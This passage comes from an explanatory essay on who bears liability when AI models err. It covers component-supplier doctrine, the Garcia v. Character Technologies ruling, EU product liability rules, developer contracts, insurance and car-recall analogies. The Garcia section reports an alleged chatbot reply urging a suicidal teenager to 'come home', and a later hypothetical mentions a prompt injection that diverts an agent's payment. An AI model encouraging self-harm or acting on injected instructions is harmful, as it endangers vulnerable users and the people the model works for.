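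In the fourth version, the model handles units correctly, and the developer's engineers help the integrator build the app. To save money, they recommend sending the model a shortened drug record that omits the unit labels. The model then infers the unit and is sometimes wrong. Because the defect is in the integration rather than the component, the patient has to prove that the developer substantially participated in the integration.

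Under a Restatement comment that the Tennessee court adopted along with section 5, a supplier substantially participates if the buyer invites it to design a part specifically for the finished product, or to help change the product's design to fit the part. Playing a substantial role in choosing the part can also count. Building a part to the buyer's specifications does not count, and neither does providing technical services or advice about the part alone, without further involvement. The engineers who designed the shortened record went beyond advice because they changed what the app sends. A developer that only published a guide to shorter records, or answered the integrator's questions about the model, would probably not be liable on this basis.

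The participation rule could discourage useful help. Suppose a $10,000 review by the developer's engineers would catch a missing label that causes $50,000 of harm a year. If the model is sound, a developer that stays away pays nothing for the missing label, while one that redesigns the app and overlooks another fault may be liable for that fault. The exception for technical advice reduces the problem, because engineers can point out the missing label without taking over the design. Staying away does not protect the developer from liability for an error in the model itself.

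### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida applied these rules to a language model. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself in February 2024. He had spent ten months using Character.AI, an app for talking to chatbots that play fictional or real people. The defendants were Character Technologies, which made the app; its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas; Google; and Google's parent company, which Garcia later said she wanted to drop from the case.

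The court's account comes from Garcia's complaint, which the judge had to take as true at that stage. Sewell became addicted to the app within a couple of months and wrote in his journal that he could not go a day without one character. He withdrew from his family and left his school basketball team. A therapist who did not know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder, and suspected that social media was a cause. His parents took away his phone, but he found it five days later. He told the character that he could come home to it right then. The chatbot's reply urged him to, and he died shortly afterwards.

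Garcia alleged that the app originated at Google. Shazeer and De Freitas had worked there on LaMDA, a language model for open-ended conversation. In 2021 Google refused to release LaMDA, citing its safety and fairness policies, and some employees worried that users would read too much meaning into its words. The two engineers left that November to found Character Technologies. In 2023 Google began supplying the company with cloud computing in return for a note convertible into shares. In August 2024, after Sewell's death, the companies announced a $2.7 billion deal in which Google licensed Character Technologies' model and rehired both founders.

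On 21 May 2025 the judge let most of the claims proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in it. Garcia complained about sexual conversations and remarks about suicide, which are content. She also alleged that the app did not check users' ages, gave them no way to exclude indecent material or report problems, and had characters that imitated human habits such as stuttering. The judge reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of these alleged design defects. She also declined to hold, at that stage, that the model's output was speech protected by the First Amendment.

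Google argued that it had supplied no part of the app. The judge agreed that Google would not be a component supplier merely because Character Technologies had used technology similar to LaMDA that Google had made public. But Garcia also alleged that Google contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's development, and that the underlying model was first built at Google.

In ruling against Google, the judge treated its models and cloud services differently. The models were the alleged component. The cloud services, without which Garcia said the app would not have been a product, supported the allegation that Google had substantially participated in integrating those models. The judge did not hold that renting out computers makes a company a component supplier. Commentators have described the ruling differently. Garcia's lawyer, Matt Bergman, emphasised both the underlying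 technology and the "digital infrastructure" in remarks reported by Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. *Is an AI Chatbot a “Product”?* (Edwards, Saxon and Harmon, 2025), a summary from the law firm Winston & Strawn, also relies on both.

She also did not discuss the Restatement's comment that technical services alone are not substantial participation. She did distinguish a case in which another judge had found that designing car seats together with the carmaker was not enough. Google's alleged involvement was greater. Her decision leaves some doubt about how much engineering support an ordinary developer can give before it becomes responsible for a customer's app.

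The law professor Eric Goldman fears that the ruling could make any developer strictly liable for products built on its model. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on his blog, he warns that developers might stop letting other firms build on their models and offer only their own products. The order does not go that far. Garcia still had to prove a defect, and her theory depended on an unusually close relationship between the two companies. A patient injured by the dose error would not need to prove such a relationship if she could show that the model itself was defective.

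The judge also allowed a claim that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies' wrongdoing. Such a claim requires actual knowledge of the wrong and substantial assistance. Garcia pointed to internal Google research on the dangers of LaMDA. She also alleged that Google had tailored its cloud services to Character Technologies' needs, which the judge contrasted with routine services available to everyone. A developer might face the same claim if it knew an integrator's app was giving wrong doses and kept providing tailored help without correcting the error.

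Google strongly disagreed with the decision. It said it was entirely separate from Character.AI and had not created, designed or managed any part of the app, according to ABC7 News' *Federal judge allows lawsuit that blames Bay Area company's AI chatbot*.

No court resolved that dispute. In May 2025 the judge ruled on the pleadings, deciding only whether Garcia would have a valid claim if her allegations were true. Goldman points out that evidence of what Google or Character Technologies had changed since 2021 might have undermined the inference that Google knew the app was defective. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia on undisclosed terms. The case shows that a component claim against a model's supplier can survive an early challenge, but not that Google supplied a component or that the model was defective.

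### The European Union's component rules

The European Union's Product Liability Directive makes the manufacturer of a defective component liable alongside the manufacturer of the finished product. A component can be intangible, and it can be a digital service that the product needs to perform one of its functions. A hosted model inside a dosage app seems to fit this definition easily. The component's manufacturer is liable only if the component made the product defective and the product's manufacturer integrated it or agreed to its integration. How the two firms split the compensation between them is a separate question.

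The component's manufacturer is not liable if it proves that the finished product's defect is due to that product's design, or to instructions it received from the product's manufacturer. The developer therefore bears this burden of proof, whereas in California the patient has to prove an exception to the component rule. If neither side can show whether the error came from the model or the app, this defence fails. The patient must still prove that the model was defective, though the Directive's presumptions may help her.

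In the version with the disabled filter, the developer could argue that the app's design caused the defect, but it would have to overcome the patient's argument that the model was already confusing units.

A firm that fine-tunes a model can become a manufacturer. The Directive treats as a product's manufacturer anyone who substantially modifies it outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service. Where safety rules set no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and alters or increases the danger. Retraining a general model's weights to recommend doses might qualify, but adjusting the tone of its answers probably would not.

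A firm that modifies a product can defend itself by proving that the defect relates to a part the modification did not affect. This is straightforward for a car with new brakes and a faulty airbag, but harder for a model, because fine-tuning can change weights throughout the model and no separate part handles drug units. The firm would probably have to rely on a comparison between the original and fine-tuned models, as in the table above.

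The Directive has no separate rule for a supplier that substantially participates in the finished product's design. If the developer's engineers recommended the shortened record that lost its unit labels, the defect would arguably be due to the app's design, and the developer could still invoke the component defence. A court might reject this literal reading, or treat the developer as one of the app's manufacturers. If it did neither, the patient would have to claim against the integrator, or sue the developer under national law for its engineers' carelessness.

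## Who finally pays: contracts, insurance and shared liability

The company that compensates a patient may not bear the final cost. If both the developer and the integrator are liable for her overdose, the law has to divide the loss between them, and their contract or an insurance policy may then shift it. The developer's incentive to fix the dose error depends on how much of the cost it finally bears.

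### Dividing one patient's loss

Under joint and several liability, each company responsible for an injury owes the victim the full amount. The victim can collect all of it from any company that can pay, but cannot collect it twice. The company that pays then has recourse, meaning it can recover part or all of the money from the others. Under purely several liability, each company owes only its own share, which the judge or jury sets according to its part in the harm.

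Suppose an overdose causes $2 million of harm, and a jury assigns 70 percent of the responsibility to the developer and 30 percent to an integrator that has no money. Under joint and several liability, the developer pays the full $2 million, and its $600,000 claim against the integrator is worthless. Under several liability, the patient receives $1.4 million from the developer and never recovers the rest.

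American states combine the two rules in different ways. California generally makes defendants jointly liable for losses such as medical bills, but only severally liable for pain and suffering. Its courts make an exception for strict liability claims, where each company that supplied the same defective product can owe the full amount.

The European Union's Directive makes companies jointly and severally liable when two or more of them are liable for the same damage. A company's liability to the victim is not reduced because a third party's conduct contributed to the harm, though it may be reduced if the victim was at fault. A company that pays the victim can seek to recover a share from the other liable companies under national law.

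### How the developer's $5 million becomes $1 million

In the dose example, a tenth of the $50 million yearly harm leads to paid claims, so the developer expects to pay $5 million if it bears all of them. Let *d* be the share of those claims that it finally bears. It now makes the repair only if

*p* × *d* × *H* > *C*.

If integrators end up bearing 80 percent of paid claims, *d* is 0.2 and the developer expects to pay $1 million instead of $5 million. Neither sum would justify the $20 million repair. A developer that bore every paid claim would make the repair once *p* passed 40 percent. But with *d* at 0.2, it would expect to pay only $10 million even if every injured patient won in full, so making it easier for patients to win would no longer be enough to prompt the repair.

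If the integrators also absorbed 80 percent of punitive damages, those damages would have to average more than 19 times compensation for the repair to save the developer money, compared with three times if the developer bore the full liability. Courts would rarely allow awards that large.

### What the developers' contracts cover

OpenAI's standard May 2025 agreement with business customers could shift even more than 80 percent. OpenAI supplies the service "as is", apart from a warranty that it will materially match its documentation, and expressly does not promise to correct defects. The customer is solely responsible for checking that the output is accurate and suitable for its purpose. The customer must also indemnify OpenAI against outsiders' claims related to the customer's application, covering OpenAI's legal costs and any damages. This indemnity seems to cover a patient's lawsuit over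 a dosage app.

The agreement caps each side's liability to the other at the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months, but the cap does not apply to indemnities. Suppose the customer is an integrator that pays ten cents for each of 50,000 dosage questions a year, or $5,000. If a patient recovers $2 million from the integrator, the cap may limit the integrator's claim against the developer to $5,000. If she recovers it from the developer instead, the integrator may have to indemnify the developer for the full $2 million.

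The cap also has an exception for gross negligence and wilful misconduct, so a developer that had measured 500 wrong doses a year and rejected a cheap filter might lose the cap's protection. The indemnity is less certain than it looks, because courts are often reluctant to read a general indemnity as covering the protected company's own negligence. *Customer Indemnification Obligation*, a record from ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, raises this doubt about a similar clause in Google Cloud's contract.

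Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* contain a narrower indemnity, which requires customers to cover claims related to the data they or their users submit, or to prohibited uses of the service. Anthropic could argue that a claim over the dose error relates to the drug record the app submitted, but the integrator would answer that the record was correct and the model misread it. The terms cap liability at twelve months' fees, explicitly including for negligence and strict product liability. They also require customers to tell their users not to rely on factual statements without checking them, which is the kind of general notice that would cost clinics $50 million a year to follow.

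The US government has obtained different terms from OpenAI, in an agreement that its purchasing agency approved in April 2026.

| | OpenAI, standard terms (2025) | OpenAI, US government terms (2026) | Anthropic, standard terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise to correct defects | None | None | None |
| Customer covers outsiders' claims against the developer | If related to the customer's application | No | If related to submitted data or prohibited use |
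| Cap on the developer's liability to the customer | Twelve months' fees, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct | The same, but no cap for injury or death caused by negligence | Twelve months' fees |

The government's terms are only weak evidence of what a large buyer can negotiate, because federal law generally prevents agencies from promising open-ended indemnities. Even so, the terms contain no promise to correct defects.

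OpenAI's standard agreement has changed since 2025. ConductAtlas (2026) records a version effective from January 2026, and a summary in its *OpenAI Business Terms* indicates that the twelve-month cap remains. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, add that its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition. In the same document's conditions for ChatGPT for Healthcare, OpenAI tells the healthcare organisations that buy the product to verify its answers and use independent professional judgement.

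Both developers will generally cover the damages, subject to several exclusions, if someone sues a customer because the model's output infringes a copyright or other intellectual property right. Neither offers similar protection if the output injures a patient.

### The patient has not signed anything

These contracts bind the developer and the integrator, but not the patient. Under the Restatement, disclaimers and similar contract terms do not bar an otherwise valid product liability claim for bodily injury. The EU Directive likewise prevents companies from limiting or excluding their liability to an injured person by contract.

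A contract can still affect a patient's claim indirectly, as the clinic's licence did in *Sampson v. HeartWise*. Even if the patient recovers full damages from the developer, an indemnity may require the integrator to reimburse the developer.

The Directive's one restriction on recourse prevents an integrator from recovering from the maker of a defective software component if the maker was a micro or small enterprise when it put the component on the market and the integrator waived recourse by contract. A start-up selling a specialised dosing model could use this rule, but a leading developer is far too large. The Directive does not expressly bar larger companies from obtaining such waivers, though one could infer that from the rule. It leaves recourse between companies to national law, which may well enforce a cap.

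### When the only loss is money

Contracts matter even more when nobody is physically hurt. Under the economic loss rule, a company that suffers a purely financial loss usually cannot recover it in tort and has to rely on its contract. The idea is that businesses can negotiate over such losses in advance, and that tort claims would let them escape their bargain.

Delta Air Lines' lawsuit against the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike shows how much this can cost a customer. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's Falcon software disabled more than eight million Windows devices worldwide. Delta cancelled 7,000 flights and had to reset 40,000 servers by hand. It put its direct losses at more than $500 million, according to Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike*. CrowdStrike and Microsoft blamed the slow recovery partly on Delta's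 ageing systems.

A Georgia judge ruled on Delta's lawsuit against CrowdStrike in May 2025, after Delta had dropped a product liability claim. She dismissed claims of fraud but allowed claims of gross negligence and computer trespass to proceed. Delta alleged that CrowdStrike had barely tested the update and had installed it even though Delta had opted out of automatic updates. Delta's attempts to avoid the economic loss rule did not persuade the judge, who described both companies as sophisticated businesses that could have written their contract differently. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Delta allowed to proceed with lawsuit against CrowdStrike over outage* reports CrowdStrike's view that the gross negligence claim survived only because Delta alleged a "confidential relationship" between the companies.

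Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) reported that the May ruling let Delta pursue much of its case, but the ruling did not settle how much Delta could recover. CrowdStrike expected the contract to limit any damages to less than $10 million, under 2 percent of Delta's claimed loss. CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* describes a filing in which CrowdStrike pointed out that the 2022 contract limits each side's liability and excludes indirect losses.

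If a prompt injection caused an integrator's payment agent to send $3 million to a criminal, the integrator would be in a similar position to Delta. It would probably have to claim under a contract that caps the developer's liability at a year's fees. A known weakness to prompt injection may therefore cost the developer very little, even if it costs integrators a lot.

The insurer Nippon Life took another route when it sued OpenAI in March 2026. It alleges that ChatGPT interfered with a contract, abused the legal process and practised law without a licence when used by a litigant who had no lawyer. Lawyers at Epstein Becker Green discuss the case as an example of treating AI as a professional service rather than a product. Interference with a contract is one of the torts that protect purely financial interests, so the economic loss rule may be less of an obstacle. But the tort usually requires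 that the defendant knew of the contract and intended to disrupt it, and a developer will rarely know of a contract that a user mentions to its chatbot. The case was still at an early stage in April 2026.

### When integrators can bargain for a repair

In theory, shifting claims to integrators need not weaken the developer's incentive. The integrators bear 80 percent of the claims, which is $4 million a year, or $4,000 for each of the 1,000 integrators. An integrator that knew this would pay $4,000 less for the model. The developer would then lose $4 million in sales and pay $1 million in claims, so its total loss would still be $5 million.

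But an integrator can demand a discount only for an error it knows about. An integrator that receives one wrong dose every two years probably does not know about the error, so it pays the full price.

Even an integrator that knows about a defect may not switch models. If rewriting its instructions and retesting its app for a competitor's model would cost $30,000, it would probably not switch to avoid a cost of $4,000 a year, especially since the new model might have errors of its own. Contract terms also affect how easily a customer can leave. Anthropic's customers can end the agreement at any time, while OpenAI's 2025 terms generally made minimum spending commitments non-cancellable. Even a very large, unhappy customer may stay, as Delta was still using Falcon after the ruling in its lawsuit.

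Integrators have more influence if a few of them account for most of the traffic. If ten handle half of all dosage questions, each receives 25 wrong doses a year and faces $200,000 in expected claims. An integrator that size could notice the pattern, pay for its own tests and credibly threaten to leave. If the developer corrected the hosted model in response, the smaller integrators would benefit too.

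The copyright indemnities suggest that competition can also help. Microsoft, Google and OpenAI began offering them to business customers in 2023, when lawsuits over training data were in the news. Many customers shared the same fear and could easily compare what each supplier promised. An obscure error in drug units is unlikely to attract the same attention unless somebody publishes it.

### What insurance changes

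Insurance spreads the cost of claims, but it can also weaken the incentive to prevent them. If a developer pays a fixed $5 million premium for a policy that covers all its claims, fixing a known defect saves it nothing until the insurer lowers the premium. The insurer can restore the incentive by testing the model and charging less once the defect is fixed, though the discount will not normally exceed what the insurer expected to pay in claims over that defect.

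An insurer might be better than an integrator at finding the error. An insurer that covered 200 of the 1,000 integrators would expect the error to cost it $800,000 a year, so it could sensibly spend $30,000 on testing the model and require each policyholder to add the automatic unit check, which costs $50 a year. It could also take over an integrator's right of recourse against the developer, but the cap in the integrator's contract would normally limit the insurer's claim too.

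Some insurers have chosen to exclude AI. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies in January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion, for practically any use of AI, in certain management and professional liability policies. An integrator whose policy has such an exclusion may be unable to pay a $2 million claim. Its promise to indemnify the developer is then worth little, and where liability is joint, the developer bears the cost.

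Others sell specialised cover. In 2025 the start-up Armilla launched a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that covers losses from AI tools that perform worse than expected. The insurer first assesses how well the tool works, then uses that assessment to set the price and to decide later whether performance has fallen short. This kind of policy suits a model that gets worse after an update. It may not help with the dose error, which was there from the start and barely affects the model's overall accuracy.

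### Proposals to change the split

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published a model bill for American states. The *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* would treat the most capable models as products and their developers as manufacturers. Developers, distributors and integrators that contributed to the harm would be jointly and severally liable, and those who paid could seek contribution from the rest. To divide the cost, courts would consider each company's part in causing the harm and creating the defect, how close its actions were to the harm, and what information it had about the model's behaviour and risks. The last factor would weigh heavily against a developer that knew of the dose error.

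The bill would also void any contract term that requires another company in the chain to indemnify the developer. A separate clause would void terms that waive or limit claims under the bill, probably including the twelve-month cap on an integrator's contribution claim.

Suppose these rules raised the developer's final share from 20 to 80 percent. If a tenth of the harm led to paid claims, the developer would expect to pay $4 million instead of $1 million, and still would not make the $20 million repair. It would make the repair only if more than half the harm led to paid claims. Lawmakers therefore need to combine the ban on indemnities with rules that help patients prove their cases, such as the bill's requirement that developers keep test results and incident reports for at least six years.

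Two federal proposals would also place more liability on developers. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would create a federal product liability claim against AI developers and restrict contract terms that limit their liability. Integrators would be liable as developers mainly if they substantially modified or deliberately misused a system. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to a December 2026 account by the publication Transformer. A patient harmed by a model's wrong answer is a third party, but a court might have to decide whether the answer counts as an action.

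The main objection to all three is that integrators know much more about how people use their products. In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) note that a model's original developers usually lack the knowledge to adapt it to each sector and cannot foresee the risks of every change other companies make. But those companies may not know enough about the underlying model to find and reduce those risks. Williams and colleagues therefore expect that rules for the original developers will be necessary, and leave room for rules for companies that modify models where they can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

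The objection is strongest when the integrator causes the problem, for instance by stripping the unit labels from drug records. If the developer had to pay for the resulting harm, the integrator would have little reason to spend even $50 a year on a check. The model bill handles this better than the AI LEAD Act because it lets courts assign a share to an integrator that left the model unchanged but used it carelessly. But its exception for substantially altered models is narrow. The developer must prove that the change caused the harm and was not reasonably foreseeable, and routine fine-tuning does not count.

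The integrators' knowledge of clinics is much less useful when the error is in the model itself. They know that a thousandfold overdose can kill, but only the developer is likely to know which abbreviation triggers the error. Once the developer has told them, it is reasonable to expect them to check the units and to bear part of the cost if they don't.

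## Car recalls

Splitting the cost of an overdose between a developer and an integrator does not correct the model that caused it, and a court that awards damages does not normally order the defendant to repair every other copy of the product. The United States has a separate system for getting defective cars repaired. Under a 1966 statute, the Safety Act, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect has to inform the government, write to the owners and repair the cars free of charge, whether or not anyone has sued. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which enforces the Act, processed 1,073 recalls in 2024, covering more than 35 million vehicles and pieces of equipment, according to its *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026).

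### From a suspected defect to a free repair

NHTSA does not approve cars before they go on sale, so it relies heavily on recalls to correct mistakes. A manufacturer must recall a car that violates a federal safety standard or has a safety defect, which is a defect that creates an unreasonable risk of an accident, or of death or injury in an accident. Brakes that sometimes fail qualify even if no one has been hurt yet, while a faulty radio usually does not.

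NHTSA's *Part 573* (2015) requires a manufacturer to report a defect within five working days of determining that it affects safety. The manufacturer must estimate how many vehicles have the defect, describe the danger and the planned repair, and list the events that led to its decision, with dates, including warranty claims and reports from the field. NHTSA publishes these filings, so an injured person can use them to show what the company knew and when.

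The deadline runs from the company's own decision, so a company can postpone it by deciding later. NHTSA maintains that the deadline also runs from when the company should have decided, much like constructive knowledge in negligence. Researchers can use the chronologies to measure the delay. Astvansh, Ball and Josefy (2022) compared the date each company became aware of a defect with the date it decided on a recall, for 2,120 recalls that 27 carmakers began between 2009 and 2018.

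If a manufacturer does not act, NHTSA can investigate, demand documents and eventually order a recall, though companies usually agree to one first. Within 60 days of its report, the manufacturer must send a first-class letter to each registered owner, even if replacement parts are not ready. Dealers then make the repair at the manufacturer's expense. They may not sell a new car with an open recall, but the ban does not cover used cars, except those owned by rental companies.

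Companies that break these rules face fines. In 2014 NHTSA could fine a company at most $35 million for a related series of violations. Congress raised the limit to $105 million in 2015, and it has since risen with inflation. Prosecutors can also bring criminal charges against a company that lies about a defect.

### Early warnings

Until 2000, NHTSA looked for defects mainly in consumers' complaints and manufacturers' repair bulletins. NHTSA's *Early Warning Reporting Regulations* explains that Congress concluded the agency lacked data that could warn it sooner. After a wave of fatal rollovers involving Ford vehicles with Firestone tyres, Congress passed the TREAD Act. Larger carmakers must now submit quarterly figures on deaths, injuries, complaints, warranty claims and field reports, broken down by component, even if nobody at the company has concluded that there is a defect.

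The same idea would work for the dose error, because an agency that received reports from all 1,000 integrators could spot a pattern that none of them would notice alone.

Parts suppliers have much lighter duties. Under NHTSA's *49 CFR Part 579*, they report only incidents involving deaths, as do carmakers that build fewer than 5,000 light vehicles a year. If a similar rule applied to AI, the developer would send the regulator very little, even though it might know the most about the error.

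### One part in several makers' cars

The closest match to a shared foundation model is a part that several carmakers buy. If only one carmaker uses the part, a defect report from either the supplier or the carmaker satisfies the duty of both. If several use it, the supplier has to report the defective part, and each carmaker has to report its own affected cars. The supplier must also give NHTSA the name, address and telephone number of every manufacturer that bought the part for use in new vehicles or equipment. A carmaker that reports first has to identify the supplier.

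If this rule covered AI models, the developer would have to describe the dose error to the regulator and name all 1,000 integrators within days of deciding that the error was a safety defect. It could not wait for an integrator to complain, and no integrator could leave the error entirely to the developer.

The carmaker is responsible for a safety defect in any part it installed. In a letter about a defective fan, NHTSA explained that the vehicle manufacturers would have to recall and remedy it. This rule suits cars because carmakers have dealers and know who bought their vehicles, but it would suit a hosted model less well because only the developer can correct the model.

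### General Motors' ignition switch

Some small General Motors cars, including the Chevrolet Cobalt, had an ignition switch that could slip out of the "run" position on the road. The engine then cut out, and the airbags might not inflate in a crash. The first accidents linked to the switch happened in 2005, according to Courthouse News. GM officials knew by the spring of 2012 that the defect had caused fatal accidents, but the company took about 20 more months to tell NHTSA. In the meantime it assured consumers that the cars were safe.

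GM recalled 2.6 million cars over its faulty ignition switch in 2014. Juneau Empire's *GM will pay $900M over deadly ignition switch scandal* refers to evidence that the company's lawyers and engineers had concealed the problem for nearly a decade. Counts of the deaths vary. According to the Justice Department, GM had acknowledged 15 by September 2015. IndustryWeek's *GM Reaches Settlement After Criminal Ignition Probe* (2015) reported 124 confirmed deaths and 275 serious injuries, while Juneau Empire reported at least 169 deaths.

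NHTSA fined GM $35 million, the maximum at the time. In September 2015 the company agreed to forfeit another $900 million and accept an independent monitor. In return, prosecutors deferred charges of wire fraud and concealing the defect from NHTSA. They had charged no employees when they announced the deal. GM also set aside $575 million to settle most of the civil lawsuits. The three sums total about $580 for each of the 2.6 million cars, many times the price of a switch.

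A manager deciding in 2012 whether to report the defect could not have known how large the bill would be, and might have hoped that nobody would find out. Customers did not punish GM much either, as its US sales rose 5.3 percent in 2014, according to Michigan Public (2015), which also notes that NHTSA was criticised for missing the defect. The agency had been collecting early-warning data for about a decade by then, so having the data did not guarantee that anyone would recognise the pattern.

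### Takata's airbags

Takata, a Japanese supplier, made inflators, the metal canisters that fill an airbag with gas. Their propellant, ammonium nitrate, breaks down after years of heat and humidity. It can then burn too quickly and burst the canister, throwing metal fragments at the people in the car.

Takata admitted giving carmakers false and manipulated test data from 2000 to 2015, according to the Justice Department's *Takata Corporation Pleads Guilty, Sentenced to Pay $1 Billion in Criminal Penalties*. It kept doing so after inflators had begun to injure and kill people. Senior executives learned of the fraud years before the company disciplined anyone, according to the Justice Department's announcement of the plea agreement. A grand jury also indicted three former executives, Shinichi Tanaka, Hideo Nakajima and Tsuneo Chikaraishi, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Takata agrees to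 plead guilty and pay $1 billion* (2017). An integrator that relies on a developer's published test results is in much the same position as those carmakers.

Nineteen carmakers recalled about 67 million Takata airbags in the United States. Each carmaker normally runs its own recall, but these companies all needed replacement inflators at once, and there were not enough. NHTSA set the order of repairs, dividing the vehicles into 12 groups and giving priority to older cars in hot, humid states. Its deadlines for having parts available ran from March 2016 to September 2020, and an independent monitor checked each company's progress. Some owners received a new inflator of the same defective design as a stopgap, because it was less likely to explode than an old one. They had to return later for a permanent replacement.

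The repairs took years, according to figures from the Los Angeles Times' *Automakers need to expedite Takata air bag recalls affecting 42 million cars* (2016), the Las Vegas Review-Journal and NHTSA.

| Date | Inflators in the count | Repaired | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 69 million, including future recalls | 12.5 million | 18% |
| Late 2018 | 50 million | 33.3 million | 67% |
| January 2021 | 67 million | 50 million, including those otherwise accounted for | 75% |

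Concentrating on the most dangerous cars worked better. The repair rate for 2006 Ford Rangers that owners had been told not to drive rose from 6 to 82 percent between January and October 2018, according to NHTSA. But NHTSA now puts the confirmed US death toll at 28, up from 11 in December 2016. One of the dead was driving a 2002 Honda Accord in Kentucky. Honda had recalled the car in 2011 and tried more than 300 times to reach its owner, as Claims Journal's *U.S. Confirms Another Honda Death from Faulty Air Bag* (2022) reports.

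Takata's $1 billion criminal penalty consisted of a $25 million fine, $125 million for injured people who had not yet settled with the company, and $850 million for carmakers' recall costs. Lawyers for some victims objected that carmakers would use the deal to avoid liability, according to Fortune (2017). Takata filed for bankruptcy in June 2017 and sold most of its assets. Spread over 67 million inflators, the $850 million comes to less than $13 each, which almost certainly did not cover a new part and a mechanic's time.

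The recall continued because the carmakers were responsible for the repairs whether or not Takata could reimburse them. People whose injuries the fund did not fully cover could still try to claim from the company that had sold the car.

Recalls rose sharply at the time of the GM and Takata scandals. The Congressional Research Service (2017) counted 16.3 million recalled vehicles and parts in 2013 and 87.5 million in 2015. It attributed the increase to the two scandals, stricter laws and reporting rules, larger fines, and NHTSA's late detection of problems. Some of the rise may therefore reflect more caution among carmakers, but much of it was a backlog of old defects.

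### How lawsuits help to start recalls

A lawsuit played a large part in exposing the defect in GM's ignition switch. After Brooke Melton died in her Cobalt in 2010, her parents sued, and an engineer working for their lawyer compared switches from different cars. He found that GM had changed the switch without changing its part number. This had misled the company's investigators, who could not understand why later cars had fewer problems.

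In *The Role of Private Litigation in the Automotive Recall Process*, Reynolds (2017) examined the GM and Takata recalls and several others, and compared recalls that followed lawsuits with those that didn't. According to a summary by the Center for Justice & Democracy, a group that campaigns to protect the right to sue, the recalls that followed lawsuits were four times larger on average, and the vast majority involved more dangerous defects (*Litigation's Safety Role*, 2019).

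Those averages do not show what share of recalls would not have happened without a lawsuit. A dangerous defect in millions of cars injures more people and so leads to more lawsuits, even if the lawsuits have no effect on the recall. Reynolds's case studies are better evidence of causation, because they trace how claimants' lawyers questioned employees, obtained documents and had parts examined. In some cases the lawyers uncovered defects that neither the manufacturer nor NHTSA had fully understood.

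Caps on damages give lawyers less reason to pay for an investigation, and confidential settlements can keep the findings from regulators and other victims. The dose error would be hard for a lawyer to discover, since a single patient's records would show only one wrong answer. But a court order for the developer's test results might reveal the other 499 wrong answers.

### How many cars get repaired

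NHTSA measures a recall's success by its completion rate:

completion rate = vehicles repaired / (vehicles recalled − vehicles scrapped, stolen or exported).

The average repair rate for recalls that began between 2012 and 2022 was 65.8 percent, so about a third of the cars kept their defects. For cars up to three years old, the rate is around 87 percent. Owners of older cars take them to dealers less often, and the cars change hands more. In older recalls, the owner or the owner's address changes each year for up to 30 percent of the unrepaired vehicles. One manufacturer found that about 45 percent of owners with open recalls might not be receiving its notices.

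Other owners receive the letter and ignore it. In two surveys, about 40 percent gave inconvenience as the main reason for leaving a car unrepaired. Many owners of cars with Takata airbags wrongly thought the only danger was that the airbag might not inflate. Words like "kill" and "explode" prompted more of them to act than "defective" or "faulty". Specific information worked better than general caution, as with warnings about AI.

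Manufacturers can get more recalled cars repaired if they try harder. Repair rates were two to three times higher when state motor-vehicle departments sent letters than when owners received only manufacturers' notices, and sending mechanics to owners' homes also helped considerably. Australia went further and banned cars with unrepaired Takata airbags from the road by refusing to register them, and 99.9 percent of the affected vehicles were dealt with. NHTSA warns that a similar rule in the United States would most burden poorer households, which tend to own older cars.

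There is less evidence on whether these repairs prevent accidents. The economists Yong-Kyun Bae and Hugo Benítez-Silva found in 2011 that a 10 percent increase in a model's recall rate reduced its accidents by 0.8 to 1.6 percent. The effect is modest, as one would expect when driver error causes most crashes. Models with higher repair rates also had fewer accidents afterwards, though owners who respond to recall letters may also be more careful drivers. An article from the Cato Institute expresses doubt that recalls benefit the public overall, and criticizes NHTSA for estimating the cost of its safety standards but never that of recalls.

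### Recalls by software update

A carmaker saves money when owners skip a conventional recall repair, so it has a reason not to press them to come in. If the repair costs $100 and the recall covers a million cars, the carmaker pays $65.8 million at the average completion rate of 65.8%, instead of $100 million. A remote software update costs about as much to write and test whether it reaches one car or a million, so the carmaker saves almost nothing by leaving cars unrepaired.

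A software recall can be fast. In April and May 2026, several cars run by Waymo, the driverless-taxi company that shares a parent with Google, drove into freeway construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo restricted freeway driving, decided on a recall on 8 June and began updating the software on 16 June. By 29 June every affected car capable of driverless operation had the new version, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo owned all 3,871 recalled vehicles, so it didn't need letters or dealers, but a company that sells its cars to the public still has to notify the owners.

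Fully completing the recall did not solve the problem. Waymo cars had eight more incidents involving closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. The company updated the software again on 6 November, but three days later another three cars drove into lanes closed off by cones (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). California then barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide. On 19 November it filed two recalls, one for closed lanes and the other for cars that did not stay stopped when police signalled by hand. Each covered 4,488 vehicles, and one still had no final fix at the end of the month (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

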